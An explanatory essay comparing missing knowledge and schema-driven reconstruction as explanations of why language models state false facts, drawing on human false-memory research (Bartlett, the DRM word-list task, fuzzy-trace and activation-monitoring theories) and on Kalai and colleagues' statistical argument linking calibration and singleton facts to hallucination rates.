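# Missing Knowledge or Schema-Driven Reconstruction: Why Language Models Fabricate

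## What are the two explanations of fabrication, and what does each predict?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer most everyday factual questions correctly, but their wrong answers tend to be as fluent and assured as their correct ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the fact has little basis for telling them apart. A *fabrication* is a specific false statement that a model presents as fact.

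In a hypothetical case, someone asks a chatbot where a little-known bridge engineer called Ferrante was born. The chatbot answers "Naples", but Ferrante was born in Cleveland, Ohio.

One explanation is that the model lacks the fact. Perhaps its training data held no text about Ferrante's origins, or the model retained nothing usable from the text it had. Either way, the model has a *knowledge gap*. The other explanation is that the model filled this gap by rebuilding an answer from a *schema*, meaning general knowledge of how things of a kind usually are. Ferrante is an Italian surname, people with Italian surnames often come from Italy, and Naples is a large Italian city. This explanation predicts that the model would have answered the same way about many other engineers. Psychologists describe something similar in people, who can remember an object that was never in a room because such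 rooms usually have one. Some suppose this happens because memory keeps the gist of an experience apart from its exact form.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

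$$\Pr(x_0,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{i=0}^{m}\Pr(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_0$ marks the start of the text and each later $x_i$ is a token. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can take the most likely token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same question may get a different answer each time.

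The probabilities come from training. During *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, the *weights*, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a far smaller set, often tens or hundreds of thousands of sample requests with good responses. Xiao and Zhu describe the common view that fine-tuning activates knowledge the model gained in pre-training.

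This procedure can produce an answer without a stored fact. The probabilities over the vocabulary always add up to one, so some token is always the most likely after "Ferrante's birthplace is", whether the training data held a thousand pages on Ferrante or none. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of research by the company that makes Claude, describes models as "always supposed to give a guess for the next word". The model can also reply "I don't know", but that reply is another string of tokens and has to be more likely than "Naples". Fine-tuning can raise its probability enough for that to happen.

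A fact in a model's answer can come from *parametric knowledge* or from *context*. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and holds in its weights. Context is the text the model can read while it answers, such as the question, a pasted document or search results. If the user pastes Ferrante's obituary into the chat, Cleveland is in the context even if it is not in the weights.

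### Fabrication, hallucination, confabulation

Most of the literature calls errors like "Naples" *hallucinations*. In psychiatry, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the word means a vivid perception without any outside stimulus, which poorly describes a chatbot inventing a birthplace. Researchers first applied the term to output that departed from a source text, such as an unfaithful summary. It now covers false claims about the world, faulty reasoning and, in some papers, answers that are merely unsure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it to mean an overconfident, plausible falsehood. Shao (2025),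 in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that such falsehoods can arise without any human intent to deceive.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates failures of faithfulness, where the output departs from its input, from failures of factuality, where it departs from the truth. "Naples" is a failure of factuality.

"Confabulation" is a harder term to pin down, because clinicians define it narrowly and NIST, the American standards agency, defines it broadly. Clinicians use it for false accounts that patients give in good faith where memory fails them. In "provoked confabulation", which *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows for an experiment, a person is asked a question they cannot answer and answers it anyway. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI uses the word for any confidently stated false content, and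 treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing. According to *Confabulation* (2024), part of the word's appeal is that it does not suggest a model has sensory experience.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations much more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model confabulates if it names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, from identical instructions. Kim and colleagues reserve the same word for confident errors that persist through every rewording and sampling setting they try. So if the chatbot answers "Naples" however the user words the question, it is confabulating only by Kim and colleagues' definition,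 and if it wavers between Naples and Cleveland, only by Farquhar and colleagues'. Rates of "confabulation" from different papers can't be compared without checking which definition each paper uses.

### Three questions in one dispute

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* whether a model that fails lacked the knowledge it needed, or had the relevant facts and followed the wrong path to an answer. This framing makes the two explanations mutually exclusive, but the Ferrante example raises three separate questions. Was the birthplace in the weights? If it was, could the question elicit it? And since the model did not answer Cleveland, why did it answer Naples and not Leeds?

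A model that fails to answer a question may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it, which is easy to mistake for never having stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compares a fact that was never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact that the model cannot retrieve to a lost key. For example, a model with a lost key may be able to state that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

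An experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows how the questions can be confused in practice. The researchers gave 31 models prompts that stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the fact, to see whether the models would answer from memory or from the prompt. When asked who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true answer. This can't be taken as deference to the prompt, because several of them could not name any of the writers even without the false statement. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that these models had not stored the names. That may well be right for models so small, but the models would also have failed if they had stored the names and could not retrieve them.

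Neither storage nor retrieval explains why the answer was Naples. The closest evidence is in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, where Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created something very like the Ferrante case under controlled conditions. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictitious people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. With probability ρ, which they could set between 0 and 1, a person's surname determined the attribute; otherwise it was picked at random from all possible values. They then asked models about people who had not appeared in training. Some of the models had also been fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, those models declined less often, and the models' confident false answers followed the surname.

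The strangers were missing from the training data by design, so a knowledge gap lay behind every one of these errors. The surname pattern supplied the content. Here a single error has both causes, and there is nothing to choose between. "Missing knowledge" answers the question about storage, and "schema-driven reconstruction" answers the question about what came out instead. (The separation is not perfectly clean. The fall in "I don't know" replies suggests that a strong pattern also affects whether a model errs at all, by crowding out the admission of ignorance.)

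The two explanations conflict only in their strong forms. The strong missing-knowledge view holds that models fabricate only when they lack the fact, while the strong reconstruction view holds that patterns also displace facts that models have stored and can retrieve. Hu and colleagues offer evidence for the strong reconstruction view. They had models choose between two similar scientists from a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact, and separately tested whether the models could supply the relevant facts about each scientist. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. In many of these errors, the model answered the separate fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain them.

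However, this test differs from the "Naples" case. In Hu and colleagues' example, the description is of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the model picks Einstein over Fermi. That could be a failure to process the word "not", and a plain question about a birthplace contains no negation. The result therefore shows that associations can override accessible facts, but not that they often do so in ordinary recall.

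### Where the predictions differ

In their strong forms, the two explanations lead to different expectations on five points.

| | Missing knowledge | Schema-driven reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts fail? | Facts that training data mention rarely or never | Facts that depart from what is usual for their kind, even well-documented ones |
| Does rewording the question help? | No: no wording can bring out what is not there | Often: another wording can weaken the misleading pattern and let the stored fact through |
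| Are errors random or typical? | Scattered over the possible answers | Clustered on the most typical answer |
| Is the model confident? | No: repeated tries disagree | Yes, where the pattern is strong: repeated tries agree |
| Does supplying the fact cure the error? | Yes | Only in part: the pattern can override the text |

Some rows distinguish the explanations better than others. Rarity is a weak test, since Calderon and colleagues find that models also have the most trouble recalling stored facts when those facts are rare. Mismatched cases, such as a famous person with an Italian surname and an American birthplace, are more informative. Typical but obscure facts also matter, because a schema can produce the correct answer without any stored fact. In Wang and colleagues' setup, at ρ = 0.9, a guess from the surname alone would be right at least nine times in ten, so a correct "Naples" would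 not prove that the model had stored anything about Ferrante.

Rewording a question can show that a fact was stored, if a new phrasing that adds no hints reliably brings out "Cleveland". It can't show that the fact is absent, because the model may have stored it but fail to retrieve it under any of the phrasings tried. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they use rewording to classify errors. A model with no record of Ferrante could also answer "Naples" under every phrasing, in which case the error would involve both missing knowledge and schema-driven content.

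The row on random and typical errors bears most directly on the content of fabrications. Missing knowledge predicts scattered errors only if we also assume that the model picks more or less blindly among answers of the right type. Kalai and colleagues found errors that fit this when they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the true date is in autumn. However, a name makes no birthday much likelier than another, so there is hardly any schema to follow beyond the form of a date. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, all suited to a computer scientist and all with dates within six years of the true one. Those errors are both scattered and typical. A fair test of the two explanations needs facts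 for which one value is much more common than the rest, as with surnames and countries.

Whether an answer counts as confident depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues count any answer that expresses no doubt, so a blind guess at a birthday qualifies just as "Naples" does. Agreement across repeated tries distinguishes between the two explanations better. Wang and colleagues asked commercial and open models the same questions ten times each, and found that agreement and the models' reported confidence both rose with how often the entities in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Shared articles, though, are only a rough proxy for the strength of a pattern.

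Experiments that supply the fact in the prompt seem at first to favour the missing-knowledge view. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which models followed fluent text over their stored answer 96% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a coherent supporting passage raised reliance on the prompt in all 31 of their models, although the phrasing of the question alone could shift the outcome by tens of percentage points. Augenstein reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned, but also that artificial test data exaggerate the problem. These experiments mostly set the supplied text against a particular stored fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The Ferrante case would set it against a general expectation about surnames, which a model might not override even if it overrides a stored fact.

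## How do people come to remember things that never happened?

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people rebuild the past from general knowledge. His best-known evidence came from a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts". Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and some warriors in a canoe take one of them to a battle. He is shot but feels nothing, and decides that the warriors are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

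Bartlett had English readers read the tale twice and write it down about 15 minutes later, then again after weeks, months or, in a few cases, years. Their versions grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and many readers left out the ghosts or explained them away. Bartlett attributed these changes to schemas, defining a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". His readers had no schema for a story like this one, so they remembered it as the kind of story they knew. The evidence is suggestive, but Bartlett reported few statistics and retested people whenever he had the chance.

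### Books in an office without books

William Brewer and James Treyens ran a more controlled experiment in 1981. Each participant waited for about 35 seconds in what seemed to be a graduate student's office, then took an unexpected memory test in another room. The office had a desk, chairs, shelves and a skull, but no books. Of the 30 participants who wrote down everything they could recall, 29 listed the desk, 29 listed a chair, only eight listed the skull, and nine listed books that weren't there.

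The experimenters left books out of the office on purpose. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that researchers who study false memory usually remove the item people most expect. In almost any other office, "there were books" would have been a correct answer, whether or not the person had noticed them. The experiment therefore shows that people use the schema, but it does not measure how often the schema misleads them in ordinary life.

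A written list also doesn't show whether those nine people remembered books or merely reasoned that there must have been some. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, put people in a similar office and asked whether they "remembered" each object they recognised, meaning that they could relive seeing it, or just "knew" it had been there. False "remember" judgments rose sharply when the test came 48 hours later, so some of these errors feel like memories. When people recognised objects that were odd for an office, though, they were especially likely to say they "remembered" them.

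People's memories of stories show the same mixture. Bower (1979) had people read texts about routine events, and they tended to confuse actions in the text with actions that the routine implied. If you read about a visit to a restaurant, you may recall that the customer paid, even if the text didn't mention it. But Bower's readers also remembered departures from the routine that mattered to the characters' goals better than they remembered the routine actions.

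Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, found two theories of recall in Bartlett's book. On the pure schema theory, a visit to an office slightly adjusts your schema, or general idea, of offices and leaves no other record. You recall the visit by working out what must have been there. This explains why people remember books that weren't there, but not how anyone remembers that one particular chair was plastic, because nothing in the general idea of an office would tell you so. Brewer and Nakamura considered this flaw fatal. They noticed that when Bartlett explained his own data, he used a different theory without saying so, in which recall combines the schema with some specific record of the event. Almost all later schema theorists have done the same.

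*Is memory schematic?* (Alba and Hasher, 1983) assembles a typical schema theory from the literature and compares each of its steps with the experimental evidence. According to this theory, people select part of what they perceive, keep its meaning and drop its wording, add relevant background knowledge, and merge everything into a single representation, from which they later reconstruct the event. Alba and Hasher conclude that memory is far richer and more detailed than the theory suggests. A good theory of false memory therefore has to explain why people make schematic errors even though they also keep a good deal of the detail.

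### The word that was not on the list

Most researchers now study false memories with the DRM task, named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. A participant hears a list such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*. Every word is associated with "sleep", the *critical lure*, which is not on the list. The participant later takes one of two tests. In *free recall*, they write down all the words they can remember, so a false memory means producing "sleep" without a prompt. In *recognition*, they see "sleep" among other words and only have to accept it as one they heard. False recall and false recognition can occur at very different rates and, as later evidence shows, may not have the same cause.

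Roediger and McDermott revived Deese's 1959 procedure in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, students heard six lists of 12 words and recalled each list immediately after hearing it. They wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists. In the second experiment, the lists had 15 words. Students took a recall test after half of the lists, where false recall reached 55%, and did arithmetic after the other half. They then took a recognition test on all the lists. For each word they accepted, they said whether they "remembered" hearing it or just "knew" they had.

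| | Recognised | "Remembered" |
|---|---|---|
| List words, after a recall test | 79% | 57% |
| Critical lures, after a recall test | 81% | 58% |
| List words, after arithmetic | 65% | 41% |
| Critical lures, after arithmetic | 72% | 38% |

The percentages are shares of all the words of each type. After a recall test, the students claimed to relive hearing 58% of the lures, though no one had spoken any of them. That is nearly three quarters of the lures they accepted. They accepted only 16% of the lures from lists they hadn't heard, so they weren't saying yes to everything.

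Recalling a list first affects the recognition test, but it doesn't seem to create much of the illusion. In *How gist and association affect false memory*, Chang, Brainerd and colleagues (2025) tested 530 undergraduates on 55 standard lists without a recall test, and compared the results with older figures for the same lists from people who had recalled them first. False recognition was about 60% in both groups, while true recognition was 66% without the earlier recall test and 80% with it.

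Some word lists produce far more false memories than others, even though researchers built them all for this purpose. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, and the most effective ones led at least 60% of participants to falsely remember the lure. The list for "sweet" produces many more false memories than the list for "bitter", and any explanation of the illusion should account for this difference.

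Unlike someone who never heard the list and had to guess, the participants heard it, usually minutes earlier, and can recall much of it. Yet they falsely report that a specific word was on it, often with a vivid sense of having heard it.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explain the illusion by proposing that people form two separate memories of the same experience. One is a *verbatim trace*, which records the experience's exact form, such as the sound of the word "snooze", the voice that said it, and its place after "wake". The other is a *gist trace*, which records what the experience meant, here roughly "words about sleeping". On this theory, people store both traces at the same time, rather than first storing the exact words and then summarizing them.

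Verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, and other material disrupts them more easily. A minute after the list ends, a participant may still remember the gist clearly but only a few of the exact words.

Now the experimenter shows the word "bed". A participant who retrieves the verbatim trace of "bed" correctly accepts it. A participant who retrieves only the gist may well accept it too, because "bed" is a word about sleeping, so gist supports true memories as well as false ones.

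The participant is then tested on "sleep", which was not on the list but fits its gist better than almost any word that was. A participant who relies on gist will tend to accept it. But "sleep" can also bring back the exact memory of hearing "doze" or "slumber", and the participant may then realise that they heard those words instead. Fuzzy-trace theorists call this *recollection rejection*. The gist and verbatim traces therefore have opposite effects on whether people accept a lure. An unrelated word such as "butter" matches neither trace, and people rarely accept it.

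This explains why "sleep" might seem familiar, but not why Roediger and McDermott's students claimed to remember *hearing* it. To explain that, Brainerd and Reyna added a process called *phantom recollection*, in which a gist trace generates false details of the kind that normally come with a verbatim trace. For example, a participant might insist that "sleep" was the second word on the list. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* (Abadie and Rousselle, 2023) gives two conditions under which phantom recollection typically occurs, both of which the DRM task meets. The person must have studied many items with a shared meaning, so that the gist is very strong, and the test word must be an excellent cue for that gist.

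If the theory attributes vivid false memories to phantom recollection, vague ones to ordinary gist, and correct rejections to verbatim traces, it risks being able to explain any result after the fact. It needs a way to measure these processes separately.

### Measuring the traces

Brainerd and Reyna's answer is *conjoint recognition*. In the original version, three groups take the same test with different instructions. One group is told to accept only words that were on the list, another only new words related in meaning to the list, and the third both kinds. A participant with a phantom recollection of "sleep" will accept it under the first instruction and reject it under the second, since they believe they heard it. Someone who merely finds that it fits the theme has no such reason to reject it. By comparing the groups, researchers can estimate how often each process occurs without asking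 people to describe their own experience.

Abadie and Rousselle used a simpler version with one group, in which participants sort each test word into "studied", "related" or "unrelated". The model behind it gives the probability of each answer. For a related word that was not on the list,

$$\Pr(\text{studied}\mid\text{related})=(1-V_r)\Big[P_r+(1-P_r)\,a\,\big(G_r+(1-G_r)\,b\big)\Big]$$

Here $V_r$ is the probability of recollection rejection. If that doesn't happen, the word produces a phantom recollection with probability $P_r$. If neither happens, the person retrieves the gist alone with probability $G_r$, and otherwise guesses with probability $b$ that the word fits the list. After retrieving the gist alone or guessing that the word fits, the person doesn't know whether the word was on the list or is only related to it, and picks "studied" with probability $a$.

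The equations for the other two kinds of word are simpler:

$$\Pr(\text{studied}\mid\text{list word})=V_t+(1-V_t)\,a\,\big(G_t+(1-G_t)\,b\big)$$

$$\Pr(\text{studied}\mid\text{unrelated})=a\,b$$

where $V_t$ and $G_t$ are the probabilities of retrieving a verbatim trace and a gist trace for a word that was on the list. There are seven unknowns, and the data supply only six independent proportions, so Abadie and Rousselle set $V_r$ to zero. In other words they assumed that recollection rejection hardly ever happened. Earlier validation work supports the assumption, but it does mean that their experiment can't test one of the theory's central claims.

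Their participants studied lists of eight words on themes such as "forest", and then did a task with digits for several seconds. For adults with the harder digit task, the estimates were $P_r=0.46$, $G_r=0.93$, $a=0.08$ and $b=0.07$. Putting these into the first equation gives

$$0.46+0.54\times0.08\times(0.93+0.07\times0.07)\approx0.46+0.04=0.50$$

The model therefore predicts that these adults will accept about half of the related words as studied. They accepted 47% across both digit tasks.

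Phantom recollection accounts for 0.46 of that 0.50, or about 92% of the adults' false memories. Abadie and Rousselle write that it accounted for half, with most of the rest due to guessing, but this seems to be a slip, because 0.46 is a share of all the related words people saw, including those they correctly rejected. The result is therefore stronger than they suggest. If the model is right, these adults hardly ever wrongly accepted a word because of a vague sense that it fitted. Brainerd and colleagues had earlier found the same imbalance in the standard DRM task, with phantom recollection behind 75% of false recognition in one experiment and vague gist behind 24%.

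### Do false memories outlast true ones?

If verbatim traces fade faster than gist, then true memories, which depend partly on verbatim traces, should fade faster than false ones, which depend on gist. This prediction is bold because one would normally expect a memory of something real to last longer. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* (1995) reported results consistent with it in three experiments with five- and eight-year-olds.

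Results from the DRM task are less consistent. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 articles in which researchers tested memory for the same lists after different delays, from a few seconds to two months. Memory for list words declined fairly consistently, while memory for lures sometimes declined, sometimes held steady and sometimes rose.

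Recall tests mostly support the prediction. In one experiment in the review, people recalled five lists immediately, after one week or after three weeks. True recall fell with the delay, while false recall stayed level. In another, both fell over a week, but true recall fell more steeply at first. An experiment with longer delays found the opposite pattern, with false recall dropping between two weeks and two months while true recall did not. Even then, people produced more lures than list words, and true recall may have held steady because little of it was left after two weeks. Coburn and colleagues conclude that lures are more persistent than list words.

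Recognition tests give much less support to the idea that false memories outlast true ones. In *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026) survey studies with delays of days and find that true and false recognition most often declined to a similar extent. Some studies found that false recognition declined more slowly, and one found that it declined faster. Fuzzy-trace theory allows false memories to fade, because gist fades too, but it requires gist to fade more slowly than verbatim memory, so it wouldn't predict equal decline. The safest reading is that false memories often outlast true ones in recall, but that nobody has reliably shown this for long-term recognition.

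### Why adults have more false memories than children

Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that false memories may not become rarer from childhood to adulthood, even though memory improves. According to the theory, verbatim and gist memory both get better with age. Better verbatim memory helps a person reject the lure "sleep", but better gist memory makes it harder to resist. A young child who hears the list may not connect *blanket*, *peace* and *yawn*, and would then have no reason to think of sleep.

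Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, explains that false recognition should rise with age when a test depends mainly on gist and fall when it depends mainly on verbatim memory. When both matter, the two effects may cancel out. Researchers had found all three patterns. In one experiment with a test soon after study, older children made fewer errors than younger ones, and in another with a delay they made more. This explanation is an appealing way to reconcile contradictory findings, but as Schooler noted, it is convincing only if researchers directly measure the reliance on gist and verbatim memory. Otherwise, they can always decide which kind of test it was after seeing the results.

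It is now well established that false memories of the critical lure increase with age, at least for standard DRM lists. Abadie and Rousselle describe a conjoint-recognition study in which false recognition rose between the ages of seven and 11, while estimated phantom recollection rose from 13% to 31%. Both then stayed level until 14. In their own experiment, 38 children aged eight to 10 accepted 42% of related words, and 34 young adults accepted 47%.

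That gap is small, but the model suggests that the two groups reached similar totals in different ways. Phantom recollection was 0.46 in adults and only 0.16 in children, which was not distinguishable from zero. Children more often had only the gist and then answered "studied", which adults with only the gist almost never did. Adults also had more verbatim memory of the list words, 0.47 against 0.23. Abadie and Rousselle had expected vague gist to increase with age too, but it did not reliably do so. The experiment supports the prediction that false memories become more common with age, but the increase came from vivid false recollection rather than a general strengthening of gist.

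### The rival explanation: activation and monitoring

Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues explain the same illusion without a gist trace. In their *activation-monitoring theory*, words are points in a network, with links between words that people associate with each other. Hearing "bed" activates its point, and some of this activation spreads along the links to "sleep". "Rest", "awake", "tired" and the other words on the list add more, so by the end "sleep" may be as active as if someone had said it. At the test, the person has to work out where this activation came from, which psychologists call *source monitoring*. If they wrongly decide that it came from the list, they have a false memory.

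The amount of activation depends on *backward associative strength*, which researchers measure by giving people a list word and counting how often the lure is the first word they think of. "Backward" means the link runs from the list word to the lure.

Considerable evidence supports the theory. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that backward associative strength is the best single predictor of false recall across lists, and that the illusion occurs even when people pay only partial attention. Warning people about lures reduces the illusion but does not eliminate it, as one would expect if activation is automatic but monitoring can correct some errors. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports that people falsely recognised related words even when lists were flashed at 20 milliseconds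 per word. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which people deliberately look for a theme, but it does not rule out fuzzy-trace theory, because people may extract meaning very quickly and without trying.

Much of the evidence fits both theories, mainly because words that people associate with each other usually have related meanings too. Even the effect of age fits both, because a child might have a weaker grasp of the theme or fewer and slower associations. To separate the theories, researchers need lists with a strong gist but weak associations, or the reverse.

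Chang and colleagues measured gist strength directly. They had 150 students rate all 55 standard lists, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how strongly each list's 15 words were related to each other in meaning. The list for "army" (*navy, soldier, rifle* and so on) scored 6.53 and the list for "black" (*white, cat, funeral, coal, bottom*) scored 3.39, yet the words on the two lists have almost the same average association with their lures, 0.14 and 0.13. Across all the lists, gist strength and associative strength were correlated at 0.49, which is substantial but low enough that each could have its own effect.

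Chang and colleagues then used both measures to predict false memory, while controlling for other properties of the lists. (The coefficients below show how strongly each measure predicts false memory when the other is held constant.)

| | Gist strength | Backward associative strength |
|---|---|---|
| False recognition, no earlier recall test | 0.34 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| False recall, immediately after each list | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.64 |

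Gist strength was the better predictor of false recognition, and association was by a wide margin the better predictor of immediate false recall. The recognition result is much less clear, because the simple correlations were nearly equal (0.50 for gist and 0.53 for association) and gist was the better predictor only after the analysis accounted for the overlap between them. Its advantage grew when Chang and colleagues replaced the association figures, which dated from some 20 years earlier, with newer ones. Brainerd, who helped to create fuzzy-trace theory, is one of the researchers behind these norms.

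Associative strength also interacted with gist, making a large difference to false recognition when gist was weak and hardly any when it was strong. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who hear a list with an obvious theme attend to the theme, while people who hear a looser list are more likely to think of associates of the individual words. They did not test this explanation, and the design does not show what participants were attending to.

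There are two possible reasons why recall favours association. The first is that free-association and free-recall tests both require people to come up with words, so one may predict the other whichever theory is right. The second is timing. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which the extra activation of a lure was detectable for at most about 35 seconds, and immediate recall falls largely within that time. When members of the same team delayed free recall until people had heard eight short lists, only gist strength affected it. So activation may explain why "sleep" comes to mind just after the list, and gist may explain why people still accept it later.

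Campoy and colleagues tested for false memories in the first half minute after people studied a list. They gave 190 Spanish students lists of five words, few enough to hold in mind at once, such as *branch, pine, squirrel, forest, leaves* for the lure "tree". The students took a recognition test either immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds of matching written numbers to digits, which was meant to stop them repeating the words to themselves. The experimenters warned everyone that the test might include misleading related words.

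| Delay | List words recognised | Critical lures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 12% |
| 3 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| 9 seconds | 84% | 22% |
| 27 seconds | 81% | 26% |

False recognition more than doubled while true recognition fell. Fuzzy-trace theory easily explains this. As memory for the exact sound of the words fades, people lose their best evidence that they heard "branch" and didn't hear "tree", but they keep the gist. In activation-monitoring theory, "tree" and "branch" have the same kind of activation, so a delay should push both in the same direction. Roediger himself, writing with David Gallo, had acknowledged that fuzzy-trace theory better explains why delay affects true and false memories differently.

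A defender of activation-monitoring theory could reply that monitoring relies on details of how the words appeared. If those details fade faster than the activation does, people will get worse at rejecting lures, which would produce these results. But this reply assumes that people store details of form separately from whatever makes a lure seem familiar, and that the details fade first, which brings the theory very close to its rival. The experiment therefore supports a claim that both theories would share, that exact memory protects people from false memories but doesn't last long.

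Neither theory explains all false memories. Coane and colleagues note that people also form false memories of made-up words and abstract images, which have no place in a network of associations and no obvious meaning from which to form a gist. They discuss a third family of models, *global matching models*, in which each memory is a list of features and a test item seems familiar if it shares features with many memories at once. These models explain false memories of made-up words well, but Coane and colleagues conclude that no theory readily accounts for all the results.

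### How a gist differs from a schema

Fuzzy-trace theory can look like schema theory with new names, since in both of them people keep the meaning and lose the detail. Schooler explains that Brainerd and Reyna developed it precisely to oppose the view that verbatim information disappears and leaves only the gist. In their theory exact and general memories exist side by side, and which of them a person uses depends on the delay, the test and the cue. That fits Alba and Hasher's evidence about how much detail survives. (Alba and Hasher had made much the same point 15 years before Schooler wrote, and he remarks that people often cite their article as if it defended the schema view.)

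The more important difference is where the general information comes from. A schema is old knowledge, so someone who had never entered Brewer and Treyens's office could have guessed that it contained books. A gist trace is a memory of one particular experience. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted few lures from lists they had not heard because they had no gist of those lists. People need old knowledge of what the words mean to extract a theme, but they learn the theme itself from the list, and it is accurate, since the list really was about sleep. Schooler therefore argues that accepting "sleep" reflects a "fuzzy" memory, a true one that is not specific enough to answer the question, rather than a false one. He reserves "false memory" for cases in which someone has planted a wrong detail, such as when a witness hears misinformation about an accident, and he finds fuzzy-trace theory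 much less useful there. His description suits a vague feeling that "sleep" belongs on the list, but it suits phantom recollection less well, because a person who recalls hearing "sleep" as the second word has added an untrue detail.

In the DRM error, the person lacks the exact memory that would have ruled the lure out. But they have stored a good deal about the list, and the error comes from what they stored, so it is not ignorance of the list. A model that knows nothing of the engineer Ferrante and answers "Naples" from his surname resembles the visitor who reports books in the office, and has no counterpart to the studied list. The closer parallel to falsely remembering "sleep" would be a model that had learned about Ferrante from several texts, kept the general picture of an engineer from the industrial Midwest, and confidently named Chicago.

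## Why does a model answer when it lacks the fact?

A model that has learned arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out a person's birthday if the training text never gives the date, because no rule connects names to birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023) built the strongest case for missing knowledge on facts like birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they proved that a model that has learned to predict text well will state falsehoods about such facts at a certain minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

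"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard is useful when it predicts "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this one, nearly all of them will be false, because few of the possible combinations of person, meal, place and day ever occurred. Pre-training optimises prediction, and a false sentence can still be a very good prediction.

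### Estimating what the training data lack

Predicting how often a model will err requires knowing how often people will ask about facts missing from its training data. Nobody can count those facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the items that occur exactly once in a sample.

Suppose a body of text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. A new statement from the same kind of source is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is also roughly a 20% chance that it will give a birthday the text lacks.

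The 20 million facts that appear once therefore only help estimate how often a question will concern a birthday that never appears. A model may have memorised every fact that appears once.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover questions, and to allow "I don't know" as a valid reply. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which chance picked from a set of equally likely candidates, independently of every other question. They also assume that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each answer, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data contain. Then, with probability of at least 99%,

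$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, and sr is the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example. $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It looks at the responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$, and is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pre-training. If it were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would bring the model closer to the data, and training would normally have made such a simple improvement.

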